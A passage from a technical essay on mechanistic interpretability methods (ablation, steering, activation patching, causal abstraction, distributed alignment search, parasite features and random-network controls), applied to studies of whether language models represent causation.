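Erasing a direction may make no difference because the network has a second copy of the information elsewhere, or it may make a difference because something else is stored along the same direction. In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) removed much more than a single direction. They studied models that feed some of their activations, called latent thoughts, back in as input instead of writing out their reasoning in words. Removing all the latent thoughts from one such model, Coconut, cut its accuracy on arithmetic problems from 35.7% to 7.7%, but its accuracy on a task about following links in a graph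 barely changed, from 98.0% to 97.8%. In a variant of Coconut whose training stages were partly mixed up, removing them raised arithmetic accuracy from 30.8% to 39.1%. A network can therefore need a component for one task but not for another, and a component can even make a network less accurate.

In steering, the researcher replaces h with h + αv, where v is a direction and α sets the strength. This allows a more specific prediction than erasing, because the output should change in a particular way and not just get worse. Adding 1 to p on a calm day raises the storm network's forecast from 0.1 to 0.9, as it should. But adding 1 on a day when the pressure has already dropped makes p equal to 2, which no real day produces. Steering can easily push a network into states it never reaches by itself, and its behaviour there may be weak evidence of how it normally works.

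Joshi and colleagues use refusal as an example. If steering makes a language model refuse harmful requests, this shows that steering changes refusal on the prompts tested. Researchers would need more evidence to conclude that they had found the mechanism behind refusal, or that steering will work on new attempts to get around the model's safeguards.

### Patching in activations from another input

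Patching uses activations that the network itself has produced. The researcher runs the network on one input, then on a second input with a different answer, and then on the second input again with some activations copied from the first run. If the output moves towards the first input's answer, it depends on something in those activations.

Aswal and colleagues score copying by how much closer it brings the output probabilities to those of the first run. If copying reduces the distance from 2.0 to 0.5, the score is 1 − 0.5/2.0, or 0.75. On the graph task, copying the latent thoughts scored close to 0, while copying the activations for the prompt scored high. On arithmetic, copying all the thoughts had the largest effect in Coconut and two of the other three models.

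Patching shows where the network holds information that affects its answer, but not what that information is. Copying a whole layer at every position always reproduces the first run's answer, whatever the network computes, because everything later depends only on that layer.

### Swapping one variable

An interchange test starts from a guess about the network's algorithm. Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c, and researchers think it computes a + b first, holds that sum in one particular activation, and then adds c.

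They run the network on a base input, a = 1, b = 2, c = 3, and it outputs 6. On a source input, a = 4, b = 7, c = 5, it outputs 16. Then they run the base input again with that one activation copied from the source. If they are right, the network should add the source's 11 to the base's 3 and output 14. Other possibilities give other results:

| What the activation holds | Output after the swap |
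|---|---|
| a + b | 14 |
| b + c | 13 |
| a alone | 9 |
| the final answer | 16 |
| nothing that affects the output | 6 |

The number 14 is the answer to neither input, so the network can't have produced it by repeating an earlier answer. Interchange accuracy is the share of such pairs on which the network's output after the swap matches the algorithm's. Pairs with the same a + b are a weak test, because the swap shouldn't change the output.

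Causal abstraction is the general claim behind the test. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write it as

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i)).

The function τ translates states of the network L into states of the algorithm H, and ω translates each edit i to the network into an edit to the algorithm. Editing the network, running it and translating the result must give the same outcome as translating the edit and running the algorithm with it. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this agreement alone doesn't establish where the network represents each of the algorithm's variables. A stricter version, constructive abstraction, assigns each variable a separate group of activations.

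### Distributed alignment search

Trained networks rarely store one variable in one activation. Suppose the adding network has two activations, (a + b) + c and (a + b) − c, and outputs the first. They are 6 and 0 for the base input, and 16 and 6 for the source. Replacing the first base activation with its source value gives an output of 16, and replacing the second gives 6. Neither gives 14, the output expected from replacing only a + b, even though the network computes a + b.

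The sum a + b lies along the diagonal, where both activations rise together. The base's activations (6, 0) are (3, 3) along the diagonal plus (3, −3) across it. The source's part along the diagonal is (11, 11). Adding this to the base's (3, −3) gives (14, 8), and the network outputs 14.

Distributed alignment search finds such directions by training. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, write the swap as

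h_new = (I − QᵀQ)h_base + QᵀQh_source,

where the rows of Q are directions of length 1 at right angles to one another. The formula keeps the base's activations except along those directions, where it uses the source's. The search works like this:

1. Choose an algorithm, a layer and a number of directions.
2. Draw many pairs of inputs and work out what the algorithm would output after each swap.
3. Make the swap in the network, and compute the usual training penalty with the algorithm's answer as the right one.
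4. Adjust Q to lower the penalty, leaving the network's weights fixed.
5. Measure interchange accuracy on new pairs.

Geiger and colleagues studied a network on a task psychologists use to study abstract thought. The network sees two pairs of objects and has to judge whether both pairs match or both differ. One natural algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the results. The researchers couldn't find separate groups of activations for the two checks, but they found the checks after rotating the activations.

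But the search is trained on the outputs it is supposed to produce, so, like a flexible probe, it may perform part of the computation itself.

### When any algorithm fits any network

The definition of causal abstraction doesn't say that the map from activations to variables has to be a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if any invertible map is allowed, any algorithm for a task fits any network that performs it, under these conditions:

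- The possible inputs can be put in a list, as all finite strings of text can.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- Every output can be reached from some activations in every layer.
- The network has enough layers and activations for the algorithm's variables, with at least one activation to spare in each layer.
- The network gets the task right.

The theorem covers swaps that use values from real inputs, as interchange tests do. To see how the proof works, suppose the adding network never computes a + b as a separate step. Because every input produces different activations, a map can give each input its own serial number and write that number into every new coordinate. The researcher then labels one coordinate "a + b". For the input (4, 7, 5), the serial number in that coordinate identifies the input, so one can work out that a + b is 11.

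Swapping this coordinate into the base run gives a combination that no input produces, with the number for (4, 7, 5) in one place and the number for (1, 2, 3) in the others. The algorithm should output 14 for this combination, so the map turns it back into a set of unused activations that makes the network output 14. Unused sets always remain, because the sets that lead to each output are too many to fit in even an infinite list, and the swaps use only as many as such a list can hold.

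The network passes the test perfectly, even though the map did the addition and the network contributed only a state that leads to the output 14.

Such a map might exist and still be impossible to learn, so Sutter and colleagues tried to train some. They used small reversible neural networks as maps and began with the task about matching pairs. With rotations, interchange accuracy fell in the third layer, which would suggest that the two checks are hard to find there. With the more flexible maps, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer. Even in untrained networks with random weights, the most complex map reached over 80% accuracy, compared with about 50% for guessing. Accuracy for one algorithm, which copies the first object before answering, stayed near 50% with every kind of map. The researchers attributed this to the maps being too small.

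The researchers also tested language models on unfinished sentences in which, for example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone. The model should complete the sentence with "Juana". The algorithm they tested for has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second. Flexible maps fitted this algorithm perfectly to untrained models of every size, from 31 million to 410 million weights, although only the two largest learned the task when fully trained.

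In the largest model, a flexible eight-layer map was almost perfectly accurate at every stage of training, so its accuracy gave practically no information about what the model had learned. The accuracy of a rotation was somewhat informative because it rose roughly in step with the model's own ability, which appeared after about 3,000 training steps.

Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss variables that a network stores in some other way, but if they allow any map, a successful match is no evidence that the network uses the concept. There is no agreed standard for which maps to allow between these extremes.

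Philosophers met a similar problem when Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that almost any object performs a given computation, if the computation only has to match a series of physical states under some mapping. Many philosophers replied that the object's parts must also have the right causal relations. The new theorem shows that causal relations aren't enough if any mapping is allowed. Geiger and colleagues accept that whether a network implements an algorithm depends on which mappings are allowed. They think the choice should depend on what the explanation is for, especially on whether it helps with generalisation and prediction. They also report that nobody had yet found a causal variable stored non-linearly in a pretrained large language model, although small recurrent networks do store some that way. This is only a weak reason to start with linear maps, since most searches have looked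 only for linear structure.

Testing whether a map generalises does expose some bad maps. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with other names, interchange accuracy was low, as one would expect from a lookup table like the one in the proof. Testing on new sentences that reused the old names would not have revealed the problem.

### False positives from linear maps

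Linear maps can mislead too, as the storm network shows. Describe each day by two new coordinates, b and p − b. Now take a base day on which the pressure is steady and the barometer correctly reads high, so p = 0 and b = 0. On the source day the pressure is also steady, but a faulty barometer reads low, so p = 0 and b = 1. Swapping b and keeping the base's p − b gives

p = (0 − 0) + 1 = 1.

The forecast rises from 0.1 to 0.9, even though the pressure dropped on neither day and the network multiplies the barometer activation by zero. This happens because the map uses the difference in b to change p. With pressure drops on 20% of days and faults on 10%, as before, the false algorithm "forecast a storm when the barometer reads low" has an interchange accuracy of about 96%. Erasing b shows that this algorithm is wrong, because the forecasts stay the same.

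In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) call this kind of false positive a parasite feature. It needs one direction that separates the inputs into two groups and another that changes the output. The researchers prove that if the groups are compact enough and far enough apart, some invertible linear map will make the network appear to link the two directions. They prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

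The illusion in subspace patching that Makelov and colleagues described in 2024 is an earlier, special case. One direction separates the inputs but has no effect on the output, while another affects the output but stays inactive on real inputs. Patching along a line between the two uses the first to switch on the second. Wu and colleagues replied that a genuine representation may also have a part that later layers ignore, so an edit that uses such a part isn't necessarily an illusion.

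To show that parasite features occur in real language models, Sutter, Yao and colleagues invented a grammar rule that no competent model follows, in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. Under this rule, "the man next to the counter" is followed by "is", and "the woman next to the counter" by "are". They found the rule in Pythia-1B, a model with about a billion weights, using a rotation followed by a linear map on only two coordinates.

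Their other example looks more plausible. One would expect Llama 3.1 8B to work out whether to carry a 1 when it adds 27 and 64. If it does, copying "no carry" from the sum 18 + 11 should change its answer from 91 to 81. The researchers couldn't find such a variable using rotations, but they did using a slightly more flexible map. Yet when they erased the two dimensions the map used, the model's accuracy only fell from 99.1% to 98.8%. Erasing random pairs of dimensions left it at 99.12% on average.

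This suggests that the model can do without those dimensions, though other parts may have compensated for their loss. A further test gives more direct evidence against the carry variable. The same kind of map could use the carry to change answers by amounts other than 10, which would be useless for addition. If the method also finds such useless variables, finding the real carry is poor evidence that the model uses it.

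### Dead salmon and random networks

In 2009, Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. They found spots of apparent brain activity until they corrected for the thousands of places they had tested. Interpretability researchers also search through many activations, directions and layers. Aswal and colleagues cite Méloux and colleagues (2026) on this "dead salmon" effect and treat it as part of a general tendency of interpretability methods to produce false positives.

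Coconut's designers reported that its latent thoughts first spread probability over several routes through a graph and then narrowed it to the correct one, like a search. Aswal and colleagues trained a comparison model on the same sequence of lessons but replaced the latent thoughts with fixed learned tokens. This model showed the same pattern, so the pattern can't be evidence that Coconut searches by feeding its activations back in.

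The obvious control for an interchange test is to repeat it on networks with the same design but random weights. The algorithm, the flexibility of the maps, the number of training pairs and the method of choosing the best layer must all stay the same. If training made no difference, the trained network would outscore all of 19 random ones only one time in 20. The flexible maps for the sentences about Juana and Kristi would fail this comparison, because they already fit untrained models perfectly.

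Testing a random network probably wouldn't expose the false grammar rule, however. A random network hasn't learned any grammar, so it is unlikely to have a direction that reliably changes "is" to "are", and the trained model would look better by comparison. To catch parasite features, researchers need to look for a false algorithm in the trained network, as with the invented rule. If the method finds the false algorithm about as easily as the proposed one, then finding the proposed one is little evidence that the network uses it. Researchers who erase directions also need to compare the effect with what happens when they erase random directions.

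### More than one explanation

A network can pass all these controls and still match several algorithms. According to *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) showed that different algorithms can match the same network, and that one algorithm can match different parts of that network. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the map between a given network and algorithm isn't unique.

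Some of the differences are harmless. An activation that holds 2(a + b) passes the interchange test as well as one that holds a + b, provided that the next layer halves it. Others matter more. Geiger and colleagues compare two circuits for the task about matching pairs. The first circuit checks each pair and then compares the two results. The second checks the first pair, calculates the final answer directly from all four objects, and passes that answer on. No part of the second circuit represents whether the second pair matches, but this can be calculated from the two values it does have. Under a permissive enough translation, the second circuit therefore also implements the first circuit's algorithm. But imitating a simple change in the first circuit requires replacing whole functions in the second, and Geiger and colleagues ask whether we would want to count this as implementation.

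Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. The filings look and weigh the same, and only a magnet shows the difference. Similarly, a set of activation edits can narrow the explanations to those that predict the same results for those edits. A new kind of edit may then distinguish between the remaining explanations.

### Stating the assumptions

Joshi and colleagues want researchers to say which quantity they are estimating, which edits it refers to, and which explanations their evidence can't distinguish. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) propose that a published paper should state in its abstract whether it makes a causal claim, name its strategy for supporting the claim, list the assumptions, test at least one of them, and explain how the conclusions would change if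 the assumptions failed. They take the idea from econometrics, where authors who make a causal claim have to explain why their data can support it.

For patching, the assumptions include that the edit doesn't switch on a normally inactive pathway. For distributed alignment search, they include that training the map finds a real correspondence and not an artefact. The false positives above violate both assumptions. Lin and Liu object that papers report a high score, such as interchange accuracy, instead of explaining why the score would identify the mechanism.

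None of ten prominent papers checked had a section on these assumptions, though six discussed some of them. Eight used a score in place of such an explanation, at least in part. The ten papers were chosen deliberately, so these numbers don't show how common the practice is. A larger check of 30 papers also found no such section, but the two people doing it saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they could hardly have found one. They also agreed on how far the assumptions were disclosed for only 57% of the papers.

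Listing assumptions would tell readers which control to look for, though it wouldn't make them true. Researchers who listed the assumption that their search had found no artefacts would have an obvious reason to include random networks as a control.

### Predicting behaviour on new inputs

A correct account of how a network works should help predict when it will fail. Huang and colleagues tested this on five tasks, including the one with two names and a giver. In another, the model has to say whether an item's price lies between two bounds. The researchers knew from earlier work an algorithm that compares the price with each bound and then checks that it satisfies both. They had also used distributed alignment search to locate the algorithm's variables in the model.

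They then changed the inputs in ways that shouldn't matter, such as replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign, and the model made more mistakes. They tried to predict which answers were wrong without knowing the right ones.

Their best method, counterfactual simulation, copies the value of the algorithm's variable from the new input into runs on several familiar inputs that the model gets right. If those runs produce the answer the model gave to the new input, that answer probably came from the usual mechanism, and the method predicts that it is correct. If the results vary, something else in the new input probably influenced the answer, and the method predicts a mistake.

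The measure of success was how often a method scored a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. On familiar kinds of input, the methods based on causal variables did about as well as the model's own output probabilities, or slightly better. They did significantly better on changed inputs, and counterfactual simulation improved the average score by 13.84% over earlier methods. Those earlier methods included probes trained to predict mistakes from activations that were chosen without regard to what the activations do.

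Correctly predicting a network's mistakes on unfamiliar inputs is better evidence for a mechanism than interchange accuracy alone, because a map that had only memorised its training pairs would be unlikely to do so. It doesn't show which algorithm the network uses, since two algorithms that depend on the same variable could predict the same mistakes. The method also requires researchers to propose an algorithm first. They can write one in a line for adding numbers or checking a price, but there is no agreed algorithm for recognising that one event caused another.

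## The tests applied to causation in language models

Researchers have no such algorithm to look for, so most searches for causation inside language models begin with a probe. Ding and Zhang's probe is among the most detailed, and they then edited activations in several ways.

### A gap between the probe and the answer

Ding and Zhang collected immediate answers to the 80 anti-commonsense CLadder questions from eight models with between half a billion and 72 billion weights. They also used a linear probe to read each model's activations at the last token of the question. They trained the probe only on commonsense questions and applied it unchanged to the anti-commonsense ones. They repeated the main comparison on a ninth model.

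The probe was right at least 96.9% of the time in every model, compared with 35.0% to 52.5% for the models' own answers. Ding and Zhang call this gap "causal tongue-tie". In their view, the activations contain the answer that the evidence supports, but the model relies on common sense when it outputs "Yes" or "No".

As a control, probes trained on random labels, fixed for each type of cause and effect, scored 64% to 69%. The real probe scored at least 91.9% at two layers chosen in advance, so a lucky choice of layer doesn't explain its accuracy. When Ding and Zhang sent the activations from earlier layers straight to the output layer, the answers were right only 50% to 58% of the time, so the probe detected information that the network had not yet turned into an answer.

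The claim about common sense is weaker. The right answer was "Yes" for 47.5% of the questions, and two of the models got exactly that score by answering "Yes" to every question. Two others answered "Yes" more than 92% of the time. A habit of answering "Yes" explains these scores at least as well as a return to common sense.

### What the probe learned to tell apart

The paper describes its pairs of prompts in two inconsistent ways. In one description, the prompts differ only in words that reverse the answer, such as "cause" and "prevent", which changes whether smoking causes cancer or prevents it. In the other, one prompt asks whether event c causes event e and its partner asks whether e causes c, which changes which event affects the other.

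The reported numbers fit the description in which the events swap places. The probe's accuracy on the seven-billion-weight Qwen model was 0.994, which matches 159 correct out of 160 but no score out of 80. Ding and Zhang also mention 80 forward and 80 reversed prompts in an appendix. They therefore seem to have scored the probe on telling forward questions from reversed ones, and the models on a different set of 80 questions. If so, the gap is between accuracies on two different tasks.

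A probe could distinguish the two kinds of question without any information about causes. If the stories usually introduce the cause first, the probe only has to detect whether the question names the events in the same order. It also doesn't have to detect that a story contradicts common sense, because the label is the same as in the real world. Where smoking prevents lung cancer, for example, smoking still affects cancer and cancer still doesn't affect smoking. This would explain why the probe worked equally well on commonsense and anti-commonsense questions. Ding and Zhang acknowledge that the label is partly confounded with the format of the question, and say that their claim rests on later controls.

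A probe can score perfectly because of differences in task format. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained probes to distinguish three kinds of reasoning in a Qwen model, and the probes were 100% accurate. But each kind of reasoning came from a different test, with its own number of answer options and typical response length. Accuracy fell to chance once the researchers removed the effects of source, options and length. Removing the effect of source was bound to do this, because each kind of reasoning had its own source. The drop therefore doesn't show that the model reasons in only one way, but the study does show that the probes' original accuracy wasn't evidence of three kinds of reasoning.

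CLadder also has regularities that a classifier can use. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports that a random forest, a classifier made of many simple decision trees, got 86.8% of newly generated CLadder questions right. It scored 100% on questions like the one about talent and effort among admitted students, and 48.6% on one type of question about what would have happened under different conditions. A random forest has no general concept of causation, so it must get many of the answers from clues in the numbers or the phrasing, which a probe could also use.

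### Common causes and new wordings

For the later controls, Ding and Zhang wrote six kinds of item and tested 24 of each. In some, *a* directly causes *b*. In others, *a* and *b* share a cause, or merely occur together, or the text uses the word "cause" when the stated evidence contradicts it. The remaining two kinds describe identical observed frequencies, and only the reported results of interventions show whether *a* causes *b*.

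A Qwen model with 14 billion weights answered "Yes" to all 48 questions where *a* directly caused *b*, and "No" to the other 96. This is the paper's best evidence that a language model can distinguish a cause from something that merely accompanies an effect. But the evidence comes from the model's answers, which were all correct and so left no errors for the probe to explain.

The probe also classified every item correctly, but this adds little evidence. When the model's answers are all correct, the items where a causes b are the same items where the model is about to output "Yes". Ding and Zhang took the activations from the model's last layer, which feeds directly into the output, so a probe that detected only the upcoming answer would also have scored 100%. The same is true of their repetition of the test on a Mistral model.

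Other results suggest that the probe doesn't detect the information the model uses. When Ding and Zhang left the two kinds with matching frequencies out of the probe's training, the probe got only 2 of 24 direct causes right, while the model still answered all of them correctly. With an older set of templates, the probe classified "a causes b" as true for all 20 items in which a and b shared a cause. This is the same mistake as treating the barometer as a cause of the storm, although Ding and Zhang attribute it to ambiguous wording in the templates.

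Ding and Zhang also put the anti-commonsense questions into five wordings, including a passive version and a Chinese one. Probes trained and tested on the same wording scored at least 95%. Probes trained on one wording and tested on another averaged 67.2%, and some pairs of wordings were at chance. Probes trained on CLadder and tested on CounterBench, which uses invented words, did better, scoring 84.4% and 91.3% on two kinds of question. But those scores were from layer 24, which Ding and Zhang picked after seeing the results. At layer 16, which they used elsewhere, the scores were 50.6% and 60.6%. By Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of uniformity, these results are poor evidence of a single representation of causal direction.

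The seven-billion-weight model was right 26.3% of the time when asked whether c caused e, but 98.8% of the time when it had to choose between "c → e" and "e → c". Ding and Zhang attribute the failures to the ordinary yes-or-no question. This conclusion is less certain for two reasons. Ding and Zhang count "Yes" as the right answer to every question of the form "did c cause e?", although a careful reader might say "No" if c prevents e. Someone who followed common sense would also choose "smoking → cancer" over "cancer → smoking", so the choice between arrows doesn't test whether the model accepted the story's evidence.

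### What the edits moved

Ding and Zhang erased the direction they had found to test whether the model uses it. They measured the difference in output probabilities within each of 30 pairs of commonsense prompts. Erasing the direction removed 96.3% of this difference. Erasing a direction computed from nonsense questions removed 31.7%, and erasing a random direction had almost no effect.

Erasing the direction was likely to have a large effect whatever the direction represents. Ding and Zhang computed it as the main difference between the activations of paired commonsense prompts, and they erased it just before the output, where no later layer could compensate. The random direction is a weak control because it contains very little of that difference. A better control would be the main difference between prompts that vary in something unrelated to causation, such as active and passive sentences.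 Ding and Zhang also tried a method designed to erase all the information about the label that a linear probe can use, and it removed only 21.6% of the difference between the outputs. Most of that difference may therefore not come from the information the probe uses.

Steering along the direction changed accuracy by at most 2.5 percentage points, but with only 80 questions, the experiment could not reliably detect changes smaller than about 10 points.

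Patching looks more successful. Ding and Zhang took 42 anti-commonsense questions that the model got wrong and replaced its activations with those from commonsense questions it got right, matching the type of causal graph where they could. This corrected 24 of the 42 answers (57.1%). Using activations from randomly chosen questions instead corrected 13.

But the experiment replaced the whole state at the last token after the last layer. The network computes its answer from that state alone, so it had to give the same answer it had given to the donor question. The 24 successes are the cases where the donor's answer was the right one. The result would have been the same with questions about geography, so it is no evidence that the activations represent causation.

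### Other searches inside language models

Some studies change the names in a causal question but keep its structure. *Caliper* (2026) reports that replacing variable names with placeholders lowered five models' average accuracy on CLadder's questions about interventions from 61.8% to 54.2%. Accuracy on questions about associations stayed the same, but it was already near chance at 50.8%, so there was little room for a drop.

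In *Vernier*, Yu (2026) asked whether the placeholders remove information the model needs or only stop the model from using it. Yu gave several models a little extra training on the original and placeholder versions of 1,500 CLadder questions. Where this closed the gap between the two versions, a probe also became better at recovering the original kind of variable name from the placeholder version. In three models, patching activations from one version into the other at the point of decision also transferred the answer.

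Yu takes this as evidence that the model already had the information but read it out differently. That may be right, but the patch shows only that an answer can be transferred between two versions of a question. Yu says the method doesn't prove that the model has learned a causal algorithm. Two tasks unrelated to causation showed a similar pattern, which suggests that the problem is a general sensitivity to names.

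Xun (2026), in *Evidence-Type Competition*, comes closer to separating causation from association. Xun trained small transformers on invented worlds and tested them in 50 where a hidden common cause makes X and Y negatively correlated, although raising X in fact raises Y. Each prompt gave a few records from one world and asked what would happen to Y if someone set X. One network trained and answered with only passive observations in its prompts, another with only the results of setting X, and a third with both:

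| Records in the prompt | Right direction of change | No clear change | Wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations only | 7 | 14 | 29 |
| Both | 18 | 13 | 19 |
| Results of setting X only | 41 | 5 | 4 |

The network trained on both observational and experimental records often followed the correlation even when the prompt included experimental results. When Xun deleted the observations from the prompts, the network's predicted effect rose from −0.09 to 0.56 times the true effect. Xun concludes that the network could use experiments but that the observations kept it from doing so.

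To find where this happens, Xun ran the network with the observations blanked out and copied the activations at their positions into an ordinary run. Copying them in any of the first four layers restored the whole effect. That is unsurprising for the earliest layers, where the copy amounts to blanking out the observations. Copying them in any of the next three layers still restored 81% to 92% of the effect, which is more informative because it means the network used those positions until late in the run.

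The main weakness is that X had a positive effect on Y in every training world. A network could score well by always predicting an increase, and Xun found that the networks had partly learned to do this. In worlds from CLadder where the effect was negative, 96.3% of the predictions were still positive. Deleting the observations may therefore have restored the networks' default of predicting an increase as well as their use of experiments.

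Xun then retrained the networks with effects of both signs. The network that received only experimental results predicted 0.74 times the true effect, so it had learned to infer the sign from experiments. The network that received both kinds of record barely responded to X. These results concern whether X raises or lowers Y, not which of the two is the cause.

A different problem arises when two things always match. Suppose a button switches on a lamp, and an indicator copies the lamp. Observations would be the same if the button switched on the indicator and the lamp copied it. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Retention in Interactive Agents*, use such pairs to show that an agent can do well at a task without its activations determining which thing an action directly affects. They also trained a probe to read what an action directly affects from the last layer of a Qwen model.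 It scored 0.958 on systems like those it had trained on, but 0.583 when the effects came after a different delay.

Miller, Schölkopf and Guo (2025), in *Counterfactual reasoning*, studied how transformers trained on artificial data answer counterfactual questions. Like Butkus and Kriegeskorte's network, theirs learned to infer the noise from the observed case and apply it to the imagined one. But again, the researchers had built a task that a network could not do well without this method.

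### A test that separates causation from association

None of these edits reverses which of two events is the cause while keeping the association between them fixed. Butkus and Kriegeskorte's edit of one coefficient in a small transformer comes closest. The table of X and Y fits two opposite causal models, so it allows a sharper test. The test described here is a proposal, not a published result.

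The prompt gives the frequencies in the table and states that X causes Y and that there are no hidden common causes. One of three questions follows:

- Among the cases where X happened, how often did Y happen?
- If someone makes X happen, how often will Y happen?
- If someone makes Y happen, how often will X happen?

The right answers are 0.8, 0.8 and 0.5. If Y causes X in the prompt instead, they are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.8. The model has to get both sets right before the researchers edit anything, because otherwise it isn't using causal direction, and there is nothing to explain.

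The researchers then look for a few directions in the activations that carry "X causes Y" or "Y causes X":

1. Choose a layer in advance, and edit only the tokens of the description, which come before the question.
2. Take a base prompt in which X causes Y, and a donor prompt in which Y causes X and the frequencies are different.
3. Use distributed alignment search with a linear map to find directions which, when copied from the donor, change the base prompt's answer about setting X from 0.8 to 0.5.
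4. Keep the directions fixed and test them on new prompts with all three questions.

Editing the activations at the description avoids the problem with Ding and Zhang's patch, because those activations can't depend on later text and so are the same whichever question follows. A model could still compute several answers in advance, so the donor needs its own frequencies. For example, if Y happens in 30% of the donor's cases, and X happens in 70% of cases with Y and 20% of cases without it, the donor's answers to the three questions are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.7.

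Because the search trains only on the question about setting X, the other two answers are real predictions:

| What the edit does | Y, observing X | Y, setting X | X, setting Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverses the causal direction | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Changes nothing the network uses | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Removes the association | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Makes all interventions seem to have no effect | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
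| Copies the donor's answers | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

An uncertain or damaged network might also output 0.5 for almost any question. The researchers should therefore repeat the test with the donor's frequencies in the base prompt. Reversing the direction should then move the answer about setting X from 0.6 to 0.3.

To test more than one domain, researchers could find the directions using medicines and diseases, then try them on machines, prices and invented words. They should also vary the wording, with sentences such as "Y results from X". In a harder version, the prompt reports only that X happened in 80% of cases when someone made Y happen and in 20% when someone prevented Y, so the model has to infer which event causes the other. If causation runs only one way, Y causes X, and setting X will leave Y at 50%, although the prompt never mentions setting X.

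The same edit shouldn't change how the model handles non-causal relations. If a prompt says that X is heavier than Y, the edit shouldn't make the model answer that Y is heavier. If it does, the directions probably encode the order of two names in a sentence, which the network may use for many relations.

The search needs the same two controls as other interchange tests. One is to run it on a network with random weights, and the other is to look for a false target in the trained network. The false target could be an edit that changes the answer about observing X from 0.8 to 0.5 but leaves the answer about setting X at 0.8, because no causal model that fits the table behaves this way.

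A pass in one domain would show that the network uses a causal model of that domain, at least for two variables. The network would have one representation of what causes what, which affects its answers about interventions but not its answers about observations. If the same few directions also worked for new subjects, new wordings and experiments described in the prompt, that would be strong evidence of a general concept. It still wouldn't show that the network would consider a hidden common cause nobody had mentioned, could answer counterfactual questions, or would use the concept when giving medical advice without being asked about "setting" a variable.

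A failed test would be harder to interpret. The network might store the direction of causation in a non-linear form, keep several copies of it, or work it out only after reading the question. If the edit worked for diseases but not for machines, the network might have separate causal models, or a shared one in a layer the researchers didn't try. If the edit also changed the answer about observing X, it altered the association, but a different edit might still isolate the direction of causation. A network that answers all three questions correctly across many subjects and wordings must be distinguishing seeing from doing, even if researchers can't find where it does so.
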